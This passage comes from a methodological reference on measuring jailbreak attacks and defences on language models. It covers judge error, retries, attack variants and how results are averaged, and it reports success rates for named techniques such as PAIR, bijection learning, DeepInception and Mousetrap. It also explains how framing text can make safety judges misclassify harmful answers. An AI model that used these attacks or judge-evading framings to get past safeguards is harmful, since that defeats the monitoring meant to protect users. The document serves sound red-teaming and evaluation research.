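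- The model cannot decode or follow the transformed request, so it replies harmlessly.
- The evaluator cannot read an obfuscated answer and misses the harm in it.
- The model recognises the form of a jailbreak and refuses, whatever the request inside.
- The model's safeguards really do withstand the attacks.

How the team chose the seeds may also contribute (own inference). A seed qualified only if the evaluator judged at least two of twelve models' answers to its plain wording unsafe, but its jailbroken versions did not have to pass a similar test. This biases the comparison towards unsafe answers in the plain condition. The rule does reduce the floor effect, because it removes requests that every model refuses.

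A gap one or two points below zero is weak evidence of a real difference, because chance could explain it. If a model's plain rate is 11%, measuring it on 264 seeds gives a standard error of 1.9 points (own calculation).

A tester could narrow down the explanations by applying the same jailbreaks to harmless requests. A model that refuses those is reacting to the form of the prompt. If it gives an unrelated answer, it probably did not understand the transformed request. Maple and colleagues say they may test separately for refusals triggered by the jailbreak and by the hazard. Human labels on the answers given under attack would show how much harm the evaluator missed.

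### From two conditions to four

To test a defence with this design, an evaluator runs every seed in four conditions and records the share of unsafe answers in each.

| | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | P₀ | P_D |
| Attacked request | A₀ | A_D |

Each comparison answers a different question.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| A₀ − P₀ | How much do the attacks add on the undefended model? |
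| A_D − A₀ | Does the defence raise or lower attack success? |
| P_D − P₀ | Does the defence change the answers to plain harmful requests? |
| A_D − P_D | How much do the attacks add when the defence is on? |
| (A_D − P_D) − (A₀ − P₀) | Does the defence change how much the attacks add? |

The last row is the defended Resilience Gap minus the undefended one, and it can mislead on its own. Suppose the undefended model gives unsafe answers to 10% of plain requests and 30% of attacked ones, a gap of 20 points. The table shows three invented defences for that model.

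| Defence | Plain, defended | Attacked, defended | Change under attack | Defended gap | Difference of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10% | 20% | −10 | 10 | −10 |
| S | 20% | 30% | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| T | 2% | 25% | −5 | 23 | +3 |

R and S shrink the gap equally, but S does it only by making the model less safe on plain requests. T lowers both rates but widens the gap, as one would expect from a filter that recognises plainly worded harmful requests but misses most disguised ones. A ranking by Resilience Gap would place S above T, although S lowers neither rate.

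The difference of differences also depends on whether the evaluator measures the effect in percentage points or proportions. A defence that halves both rates, from 10% to 5% without a jailbreak and from 30% to 15% with one, cuts the gap from 20 points to 10. The proportional effect is the same in both cases, so the smaller gap is no evidence that the defence works specifically against jailbreaks.

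An operator who wants to know whether a defence causes a regression under attack should look at A_D − A₀. The difference of differences helps explain the result, but it combines four noisy rates instead of two. If the rates are equally noisy and independent, it needs about twice as many prompts per condition to be as precise as A_D − A₀ (own calculation).

Comparing A_D with P₀ does not answer any of these questions, because both the attack and the defence differ between them. The 28.8-point rise in the multi-turn column of Pratap and colleagues' audit comes from a comparison with the same flaw.

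### Harmless prompts reveal a defence that refuses everything

A defence that refuses every request would score zero in both defended conditions and look perfect in all the tables above. Maple and colleagues similarly note that a model that does nothing is "vacuously safe". The evaluator therefore also needs to test harmless requests with and without the defence, to measure how many more the defended model refuses.

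Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark about national security and public safety, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one. It reports a risk score and an over-refusal score, so a model cannot do well on both just by refusing more.

Guard models show how much the second score can matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B let through 12.5% of harmful prompts and blocked 25.7% of harmless ones, while LlamaGuard-7B let through 88.1% and blocked 0.4%. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, at those rates the Granite model would stop about 9 of them and block about 254 harmless requests, while LlamaGuard-7B would stop about 1 and block about 4 (own calculation). The Granite model might block fewer harmless requests in ordinary traffic, which may contain fewer borderline requests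 than a test set.

Some of the harmless requests should use jailbreak framings. Maple and colleagues point out that developers can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is benign. Plain harmless questions would not reveal this behaviour, which people who use the model for fiction or role-play would notice.

### The benchmark's judge

The MLCommons evaluator first checks for a refusal and decodes the answer if necessary. It then gives the answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. For most hazards, an answer that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

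Maple and colleagues checked the evaluator against human labels for 859 answers. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40, with an inter-rater reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. The evaluator passed 16.4% of the answers labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. The team had tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, which tends to increase false alarms.

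A formula given by Nguyen and colleagues shows how such errors affect a reported rate:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

In the labelled sample, the judge flags 83.6% of unsafe answers (its sensitivity) and 37.9% of safe answers (its false-positive rate). If these rates held across the benchmark, the judge would flag at least 37.9% of answers, even if every answer were safe. The benchmark's observed rates are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the sample's error rates cannot apply to the benchmark's answers as a whole (own calculation). The labelled sample probably contains a larger share of difficult answers, while many answers in the benchmark may be clear refusals that the judge classifies correctly (own inference).

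If the evaluator flags unsafe answers at least as readily as safe ones, the published rates imply that its false-positive rate is at most 11% for plain requests and 19% for attacked ones. Evaluator error within those limits could still produce the entire Resilience Gap. For example, if 5% of answers were truly unsafe in both conditions and sensitivity was 83.6%, false-positive rates of 7.3% for plain requests and 15.2% for attacked ones would reproduce the published figures (own calculations).

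Nothing in the results shows that this happened. But Maple and colleagues say that answers to adversarial prompts are harder to judge than answers to plain ones, and they don't report separate error rates for the two. To grade each model, they divide its rate by that of a reference model. They expect this to correct for errors common to all models, but acknowledge that it can't correct for errors that differ between models or conditions.

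### The same attacks under three judges

The choice of judge can change a result far more than most defences do. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first was a keyword judge, which counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which used a rubric to rate whether the answer refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was.

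The table shows the share of the 150 combinations of request and model that each judge counted as successful.

| Attack | Keywords | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The keyword rates in the second and third rows are averages of the paper's results for the three models (own calculation); the other figures and the overall rankings come from the paper. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under both the keyword judge and the classifier, but last under the rubric. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 final answers selected for the classifier merely translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal phrase and no help. A defence that rewrites prompts could make a model give the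 same sort of non-answer where it used to refuse, and a keyword judge would record this as a regression.

The classifier gave translation a much higher rate than the rubric judge did and DeepInception a much lower one, so it is not simply stricter or more lenient. The disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is right, because the two may use different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate the Qwen3 judge against independent labels. The same model also helped write or select prompts for two of the attacks, including persuasive rewording, which ranked first when Qwen3 was the judge.

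A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary answers may do badly on answers produced under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from four models. The judges included Llama-Guard-3, which Pratap and colleagues used in their audit, and the HarmBench classifier. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

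These figures exaggerate how unreliable judges are across a whole evaluation. People labelled only answers that a separate judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals. They rated 1,437 (22%) of these answers as harmful, although the paper prints 78%, which does not match its counts. The design also cannot measure how much harm judges miss. The study tested no defences, but it warns that a defence that changes a model's output may make judging even harder, for example by training the model to produce unreadable text in response to unsafe requests.

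### How a judge can create a regression

If the judge has the same error rates with and without the defence, the observed change equals the true change multiplied by the difference between the judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate. With 90% sensitivity and 5% false positives, a true fall of 10 points appears as 8.5 points. The measured improvement is smaller than the true one but in the same direction.

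A defence that changes the style of the answers can also change the judge's errors. Suppose 20% of answers are truly harmful both with and without the defence. The judge catches 90% of them in both cases, but the defended model's answers are longer and more hedged, and the judge mislabels more of the safe ones as harmful.

| | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Harmful answers flagged (sensitivity 90%) | 18% | 18% |
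| False-positive rate | 5% | 15% |
| Safe answers flagged | 4% | 12% |
| Observed rate | 22% | 30% |

The table would show a regression of 8 points for a defence that did not change safety. Adding more prompts would not correct this. With 1,000 prompts per arm, an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.00004 (own calculation), because the test accounts only for sampling error. The judge's false positives matter most on models that refuse nearly everything, since nearly all their answers are safe.

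Judges do react to style. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, compared eight judges' verdicts on 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, with and without fixed framing text before or after the unchanged answer. One framing that made a harmful answer sound like a refusal flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", compared with 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Llama Guard 4 was most sensitive to a different framing, which flipped 12.3% of its verdicts.

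Such flips would make a useless defence look helpful. If the defended model's harmful answers all sounded like refusals and the judge missed 19.9% of those it would otherwise have caught, the observed rate in the example would fall from 22% to 18.4% (own calculation, with false positives at 5% in both arms). By contrast, a moralising ending made Llama Guard 4 flag 16 harmful answers it had previously missed. A defence that prompted such endings would appear to raise attack success only because the judge had become more accurate.

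Two people checked a sample that included 100 flips and confirmed that 90 were judge errors, though one checker was an author and the other saw only part of the sample. The framings are also artificial, so the percentages don't predict how a real defence would affect a judge, but they do show that evaluators can't assume equal errors in both arms.

### Human labels from both arms

The remedy is to have people label answers from both arms and estimate the judge's errors separately in each. The evaluator can then solve the formula for the true rate:

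true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (22 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 20% without the defence and (30 − 15) / (90 − 15) = 20% with it, so the regression disappears. Labelling only the undefended arm would not remove it, because applying that arm's error rates to the defended arm would give an estimated true rate of 29% (own calculation).

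The labels must include answers that the judge passed as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. This removes false alarms but does not count harmful answers that the judge missed, so it would not detect a defence that merely makes harmful answers harder to recognise.

A practical design draws 100 flagged and 100 passed answers at random from each arm for people to label. In the example, they would confirm harm in about 82% of the flagged answers without the defence and 60% with it, and would find harm in about 3% of the passed answers in either arm. These 400 labels would estimate how much judge error contributes to the difference between arms to within about 5 points either way (own calculation), which is enough to detect an 8-point false regression but not a 2-point one.

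Labellers should not know which arm an answer came from or what the judge decided. Both they and the judge should compare every answer with the original harmful request, because a defence that rewrites prompts would otherwise change what the answers are compared with. Maple and colleagues follow a similar rule for obfuscated attacks, using the underlying seed as context. Their human labels seemed to vary more with the model that produced the answer than with the annotator, so an evaluator who tests several models should have answers from each one labelled.

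Cheaper checks can reduce the problem but do not replace human labels. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, taking the majority of three verdicts lowered the largest flip rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%. A panel of judges can share a mistake, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests that nearly all the judges consistently got wrong. Better instructions helped more, and the same flip rate fell to 1.7% when Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to ignore tone and framing and grade only actionable harmful content.

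### Equal attempts in every condition

Each extra answer gives both the model and the judge another chance to produce a "success". Nguyen and colleagues found that, on Vicuna, an iterative rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while DeepInception succeeded on 32% with one answer per request. When they allowed both attacks up to five answers per request, DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The new limit also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

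If an evaluator retries only in the defended arm, judge errors alone can create an apparent regression. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that never gives a harmful answer has an observed ASR of 1% after one try per request and 9.6% after ten (own calculation, assuming independent errors).

All four conditions therefore need the same number of tries, the same stopping rule and the same rule for combining several answers into one verdict. If an attack gets five answers per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the unchanged request both once and five times. They also recommend keeping failed calls and retries in the records. Stopping rules matter because a judge that raises more false alarms in one condition will end those runs earlier, leaving fewer answers to check.

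Giving each arm the same number of attempts does not cancel judge errors that differ between arms. More attempts make the difference larger, as this example shows for a model that never gives a harmful answer (own calculation, assuming independent errors).

| Tries per request | No defence, 1% false positives | With defence, 3% false positives | Apparent regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2.0 points |
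| 10 | 9.6% | 26.3% | 16.7 points |
| 50 | 39.5% | 78.2% | 38.7 points |

Errors on the same request are probably related, so the real increase would be smaller. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for single answers may be too inaccurate for a test that counts an attack as successful if any of fifty answers succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the step that selects the best answer.

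The MLCommons benchmark avoids this accumulation because it averages over individual answers. Each seed has more attacked versions than plain ones, but a request does not count as broken just because one of the eleven attacks worked. If it did, the extra tries alone would widen the Resilience Gap.

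## Reporting the spread across attack variants

Most attacks have settings. The rewriting attack PAIR, for example, needs an instruction template for the model that rewrites the prompts, a number of rounds and a number of parallel searches. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, call each combination of settings a variant. They object that papers usually publish success rates for one or a few variants, and that later papers treat these rates as the strength of the whole attack. One attack they cite wraps requests in program code, and its success rate on Claude-2 was 24% in Python and 74% in Go.

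Defence evaluations have the same gap. A table cell labelled "PAIR" normally gives the result for one variant of the attack, and the defence may have a quite different effect on the others.

### Two measures for a family of variants

The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the distance between the best variant and the average one, as a share of the best:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

This measure of spread is zero when all variants work equally well. If only one of V variants works at all, it is 1 − 1/V, or 0.89 for nine variants. It is undefined when every variant fails.

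Union Coverage (UC) is the share of harmful requests that at least one variant breaks:

UC = (requests broken by at least one variant) / (all requests)

Union Coverage can't be calculated from the success rates of the individual variants, because they don't show how much the successes overlap. They only show that it lies between the highest rate and the sum of all the rates. With one round of rewriting, PAIR's three templates succeeded on 17%, 19% and 24% of requests to Mistral-7B. Union Coverage was 48%, but with those rates it could have been anywhere from 24% to 60% (own calculation).

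### What the experiments found

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used HarmBench's classifier as the judge. For PAIR, they ran each of the three templates with one, two and three rounds. Their other attack, bijection learning, teaches the model a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They varied how many of the 26 letters stayed unchanged and how many examples the model saw. None of the models had an added defence.

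| Attack | Model | Variants | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

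Llama looks fairly safe if the reader sees only the best variant's 17%. The 36 variants together broke 43 of the 100 requests.

The VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on how many weak variants the tester includes. Counting only the three-round PAIR variants lowers it from 0.425 to 0.14 on Mistral and from 0.312 to 0.11 on Qwen3 (own calculations). The one-round and two-round variants added no requests to the union, so they may be the same runs stopped earlier (own inference).

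Weak variants matter even more for bijection learning. On Qwen3 and Llama, 24 of the 36 variants never succeeded, and all 24 changed at least half the alphabet. On all three models, the best variant left every letter unchanged. As the paper defines that setting, the request is in ordinary English and follows some practice examples, so Mistral's 81% may largely measure how often the model answers plain requests (own inference). A run without an attack would settle this, but the paper doesn't report one. Mistral's VSM is 0.19 among the six variants with an unchanged alphabet, instead of 0.80 (own calculation).

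A VSM therefore means little without the list of variants it covers. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal ask for that list, along with the rate for each variant and the weights used in the mean. They add that this takes little extra work, since anyone who reports a best variant has already run the others.

### More variants also means more tries

Union Coverage over 36 variants gives the attacker 36 tries at each request. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal take the gap between the best variant and the union as evidence that different variants break different requests. Their PAIR results don't show more of this than chance would produce. If each three-round template had succeeded on a random set of requests, independently of the others, the union would have been about 93% on Mistral and 96% on Qwen3 (own calculations). The observed unions are lower, at 88% and 93%.

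Running the best template three times would show how much of the increase comes from retries alone. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend this kind of control for any attack that counts a request as broken after one success in many tries. The result affects an operator's choice of remedy, because limiting repeated requests works against retries but does less against an attacker who has three different templates and needs only one try with each.

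The extra tries also give the judge more chances to make an error, and one false positive is enough to count a request as a success. This probably did not inflate the union on Qwen3 or Llama, where the judge flagged none of the 2,400 answers per model from the 24 failed variants. It may have done so on Mistral, where the attack with every letter replaced succeeded on 17% of requests after one practice example and on none after two or more. Less practice should make the code harder to read, so those 17 successes may be judge errors, and someone should check them by hand (own inference).

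### Union Coverage with and without a defence

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose Union Coverage for describing attacks. Applying it to defences is this reference's own step. The evaluator runs the same variants on the same requests with the defence off and on. B₀ is the set of requests that at least one variant breaks without the defence, and B_D is the corresponding set with it. Two lists then matter:

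- newly exposed requests, which are in B_D but not in B₀;
- closed requests, which are in B₀ but not in B_D.

For n requests, the change in Union Coverage is

UC_D − UC₀ = (newly exposed − closed) / n

A request is newly exposed if no attack variant succeeds on it without the defence but at least one does once the defence is added. This is a safe-to-harmful flip for the whole family of variants. The change in coverage can hide such requests, because ten newly exposed requests and ten closed ones give a net change of zero. The evaluator should therefore publish both lists, or at least both counts.

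In this invented example, three variants attack ten requests, numbered 1 to 10.

| Variant | Broken without the defence | Broken with the defence | Change in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 6 | 40% → 30% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 3, 7 | 40% → 30% |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 8, 9 | 40% → 30% |
| Any variant | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 50% → 70% |

The defence improves every cell, lowers both the mean and the best ASR by 10 points, and leaves the VSM at zero. Yet an attacker who can try all three variants now gets harmful answers to seven requests instead of five. The defence stops the attacks on requests 4 and 5 but makes requests 6, 7, 8 and 9 vulnerable. The total rises because the variants mostly break different requests under the defence, whereas nearly all of them broke the same requests without it.

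A gate applied to saved answers cannot produce this result, because B_D is then always a subset of B₀. A transforming defence that rewords prompts can produce it, for instance if the rewording fails on different requests for each variant.

Some requests will appear newly exposed by chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports the gap between the highest and lowest judge scores over ten generations for each prompt. Most prompts had no gap, but nearly one in five had scores ranging from the minimum to the maximum. If 100 requests each have a 10% chance of breaking under each of three variants, and the defence has no effect, about 20 would appear as newly exposed and another 20 as closed (own calculation).

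A second undefended run again measures the noise. If the defended run exposes many more requests than the second undefended run does, the defence is a likelier cause than noise. The evaluator can then resend the newly exposed requests several times with and without the defence, and judge them only on the new answers.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

Results can vary far more between unrelated attacks than between variants of one attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language-model agents turn jailbreak papers into working code. The team used it to reproduce 30 attacks, and the mean absolute difference between their success rates and the published ones was 5.7 percentage points. They ran all 30 attacks on ten models, with the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge. The models had no added defences, though the team names defences as a next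 step.

| Model | Mean ASR | Lowest | Highest | Attacks that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 of 30 |

The mean is a fair description of the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, since every attack succeeded at least half the time. It is a poor description for GPT-OSS-120B because two attacks account for almost half of the mean, while the other 28 average about 5% (own calculations). One of the two, Mousetrap, hides the request behind a series of decoding steps and succeeded 82% of the time. The other presents the request as a crime report to analyse and succeeded 51.1% of the time.

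GPT-5.1 stopped some well-known attacks completely, including DeepInception, but failed 94% of the time against one that mixes two tasks in one prompt. The same attack never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B.

The mean also depends on which attacks researchers have published. GPT-5.1 failed 65.2% of the time against the suite's three attacks that write requests as code, queries or other formal structures, and 26.0% of the time against the eleven that hide requests by encoding or masking. If the counts were reversed and the failure rate for each kind stayed the same, GPT-5.1's mean would be about 40% instead of 29.5% (own calculation).

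### Mean, maximum or union

The right summary depends on what the attacker can do. If attackers mostly paste prompts they found online, a good summary for the operator is a mean that weights each attack by its share of attempts, provided that logs give a reasonable estimate of those shares. Weighting 30 published attacks equally is unlikely to match any operator's traffic. The averages over models in the next section raise the same problem.

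| What the attacker can do | Summary |
|---|---|
| Uses attacks in a known mix, without knowing which works best | Weighted mean |
| Tests the attacks beforehand, then uses the best one for every request | Maximum over attacks |
| Tries every attack on each request and keeps whatever works | Union Coverage |

For the same data, the mean is never higher than the maximum, which is never higher than the union. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that papers use the label "Top-1" for both the maximum and the union, so a reader may have to check which one a table contains.

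The distinction comes from research on image classifiers, where attackers alter a picture slightly so that the model misreads it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, criticised papers that listed a defence's error rate under many attacks and treated the mostly low rates as evidence that the defence was strong. In his example the error rates are 3%, 11% and 99%, and the 99% shows that the defence fails. He also considered the maximum error rate under any single attack too lenient. If each of n attacks fools the model on a different one of n images, the maximum is 1/n, while the union, which counts every image that at least one attack gets wrong, is 100%.

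*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) says it is not useful to find that defence A does better against one attack and defence B against another. It recommends counting each example as broken if any attack breaks it. That is sound advice for choosing between two defences when the attacker has both attacks, but following it would remove the evidence needed to find out why a defence causes a regression. Goodfellow accepts separate results per attack for diagnosis, though not as proof that a defence is strong.

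*Position* (2024), a paper on the same kind of image attack, prefers the worst case for security-critical uses, because an attacker will keep exploiting any weakness that remains. How close a real attacker comes to the worst case depends on their access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test attacks on a private copy. The provider of a hosted model may ban an account that tries one attack after another, as Goodfellow points out. A defence with random steps, such as SmoothLLM, also makes the worst case harder to reach, because a prompt that worked in testing may fail when reused.

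Knowledge of what works on one model may not carry over to another either. In tests by Fang and colleagues on GPT-4, attacks that learn from the model's replies had an average success rate of 71.5%, against 45.0% for attacks that sample many random versions. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8% for learning and 50.9% for sampling. An attacker who had practised only on GPT-4 would probably start with the less effective type of attack, and the maximum success rate for GPT-5.1 would overstate how well their first attempts would do.

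### Objections to the maximum

The maximum is noisy and biased upwards, because the highest measured success rate is often high partly by chance. Suppose every attack has a true success rate of 10% and the evaluator tests each on 50 requests. The highest of five measured rates will be about 15% on average, and the highest of thirty about 19% (own calculations). If the evaluator runs thirty attacks with the defence and only five without it, the defence could therefore appear to make the model less safe even if it has no effect.

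The evaluator can address both problems by fixing the list of attacks in advance, using it in both conditions, and choosing the strongest attack on half of the requests before measuring it on the other half. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the best rate on the requests used for tuning and the best rate on new requests as separate quantities. Budgets also matter, because the attack with the highest success rate may be the one that had the most tries. Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its own paper, and PAIR used far more text per request than several attacks with similar success.

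Part of the growth is real, however, because each new attack that works gives attackers another option, and a longer list comes closer to covering what they could do. A maximum or union therefore depends on the variants tested. A curve of Union Coverage against the number of variants shows this, and Maple, Kumar and Tapwal plot one for each model. If the curve is still rising at the last variant, more variants would probably succeed on more requests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a similar curve of success against the number of attempts.

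A maximum can also hide gains. If a defence stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B except Mousetrap, the mean would fall from 9.13% to 2.7% while the maximum stayed at 82% (own calculation). The maximum separates models poorly as well. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-OSS-120B differ by 70 points in the mean but by 18 in the maximum. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, partly corrects for attacks that defeat every model. It measures how close each model comes to the best model in the comparison under the same attack, then takes an average or a worst case.

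Maple, Kumar and Tapwal recommend reporting other figures alongside the best variant's rate, because that rate misses the requests that only other variants break. They are answering the objection that the best variant's rate is enough because it represents what an attacker can really do. A single figure is not enough for defences either. The mean shows the many small gains, the maximum shows the attack that still works, and the list of newly exposed requests can reveal harm that doesn't show up in either. All of these figures come from fixed attacks, so they understate what an attacker who adapts to the defence can do.

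## CASCADE and the choice of an average

After summarising the attacks on each model, an evaluator still has to combine the results across models, and most papers do this by taking another average. Depending on which formula is used, the same results may rank a defence first or level with no defence.

Luo and Han's framework, CASCADE, selects combinations of defences that reduce attack success without much harm to ordinary answers. They state the formula for their average and publish the cells used to compute it, so readers can check how averaging affects the results.

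### How CASCADE selects defences

The study covers 19 single-turn attacks, 15 defences and nine models, with 100 harmful goals and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Luo and Han worked in four steps:

1. They ran the attacks on six undefended models and kept the most effective ones from each group of similar attacks.
2. They measured how much each defence, or combination within one stage, lowered the quality of ordinary answers, and dropped the worst.
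3. They tested the remaining defences against the selected attacks.
4. They combined the preferred defences from different stages, dropped the combinations that hurt answer quality most, and tested the rest.

Five attacks remained after the first step. Adaptive combines a fixed template with an optimised suffix. DSN ("Don't Say No") uses suffixes optimised to suppress refusals. Refusal Suppression forbids the model to use the usual refusal phrases. SequentialBreak hides the request in a series of other prompts, such as a question bank. In ReNeLLM, another language model rewrites the request and nests it in a scenario.

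Every group of attacks has a fixed number of queries per goal: 5 for simple templates, 15 for optimised suffixes, 36 for disguises and 80 for prompts written by a language model. An attack with several variants divides the budget among them, so SequentialBreak's three templates get 12 tries each. The success measure counts a goal as broken if any try works:

ASR@max_q = (goals broken by at least one try within the budget) / (all goals)

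An attack has the same budget with and without a defence, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, but a large budget can hide a regression. Defensive Prompt Patch, which appends an optimised safety text to the prompt, left ReNeLLM's success rate on GPT-3.5 at 95%. But the average success rate of a single ReNeLLM run of up to 20 queries, which Luo and Han also report, rose from 63% to 70%. Part of the rise may be noise, because the single-run rate also rose to 68% with a perplexity filter, which can only block prompts.

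Guards accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. WildGuard, a classifier that blocks harmful prompts, cut it by 79.9% on its own. The best single defence that modifies the prompt, a safety reminder, cut it by 18.1%. Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences for different priorities.

| Priority | Defences | Mean percentage reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
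|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Memory | Two input guards, one of them small | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |

These reductions compare each combination with the undefended model, so they don't show whether adding the last layer helped. The two input guards in the answer-quality combination score 82.3% without the output guards. Adding the output guards raised the score by 12 points, but in five of the ten cells more attacks succeeded than with the input guards alone (own count). Adaptive's success rate, for example, rose from 0% to 3% on both models. Output guards can only block, so the input guards probably ran differently in the two experiments (own inference).

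Luo and Han then tested the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with reasoning turned off, using 200 goals that mostly differed from the first set. The reductions were between 84.8% and 100%, and ASR fell in all 30 cells. The combinations refused between 1.2% and 8.0% of 250 harmless prompts, none of which the undefended models had refused. The results support the recommendations but give little evidence about transforming defences, because the safety reminder in the security combination is the only one they include.

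### What the mean percentage reduction does

CASCADE's score for a defence is the average of its percentage reductions over a set of attacks A. With ASR for the undefended rate and ASR′ for the defended one,

mean percentage reduction = (1 / |A|) × Σ (ASR_a − ASR′_a) / ASR_a

For the main results, the average covers ten cells, five attacks on each of two models. The formula measures the share by which the defence cuts an attack's success, with every attack counted equally. This is a reasonable thing to measure, but dividing by the undefended rate causes three problems.

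The formula is undefined when the undefended rate is zero. It would exclude 20 of the 30 cells in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, and seven of the eleven regressions, because four of the six models had an undefended rate of zero. An evaluator could add a small constant to every rate to avoid dividing by zero, but the result would then depend heavily on the constant. DeepSeek's rise from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check becomes an increase of 1,100% with a constant of one point, and 110% with a constant of ten.

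A defence can reduce ASR by at most 100%, but the percentage by which it can increase ASR has no fixed limit. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time without a defence and always succeeds with one, the reduction is −4,900%. One such cell would outweigh the complete elimination of 48 other attacks.

Small baselines also have a large effect on the average, as this invented example shows.

| | No defence | With defence | Percentage change |
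|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 80% | 20% | −75% |
| Attack B | 2% | 6% | +200% |
| Mean | 41% | 13% | +62.5% |

The mean percentage change is an increase of 62.5%, although mean ASR fell from 41% to 13%. With 100 goals, the defence stopped 60 successful attacks and allowed four new ones. A small baseline can also make a defence look better than it is. If attack A's ASR falls from 80% to 60% and attack B's from 2% to 0%, the mean percentage change is a reduction of 62.5%, while mean ASR falls only from 41% to 30%.

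CASCADE's results for GPT-5.4-mini include a real example of this. The table gives ASR for two of the recommended combinations. The counts in the second-to-last row are this report's own calculations.

| Attack | No defence | Answer-quality combination | Memory combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 74% | 0% | 0% |
| DSN | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Refusal Suppression | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| SequentialBreak | 7.5% | 1% | 0.5% |
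| ReNeLLM | 52% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Goals broken, out of 1,000 | 281 | 3 | 44 |
| Mean percentage reduction | | 92.3% | 90.4% |

The scores are two points apart, although the answer-quality combination let through 3 successful attacks and the other combination 44. DSN broke only four of 200 goals without a defence, so the single goal it still broke under the answer-quality combination lowered that combination's score by five points. If DSN had broken one more, the score would have fallen to 87.3%, and the answer-quality combination would have ranked below the other with only 4 successful attacks against 44 (own calculation).

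A mean of percentages can also depend mostly on one large gain. In-Context Defense, which adds examples of refusals to the prompt, averages 12.1% over CASCADE's ten cells. The fall from 94% to 1% under DSN on GPT-3.5 contributes about four fifths of that, and the other nine cells average 2.5% (own calculations). Three of those nine are regressions, the largest from 91% to 97% under ReNeLLM on Vicuna. Because the baseline is high, that six-point rise counts as only 6.6%.

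### Why the main tests used Vicuna and GPT-3.5

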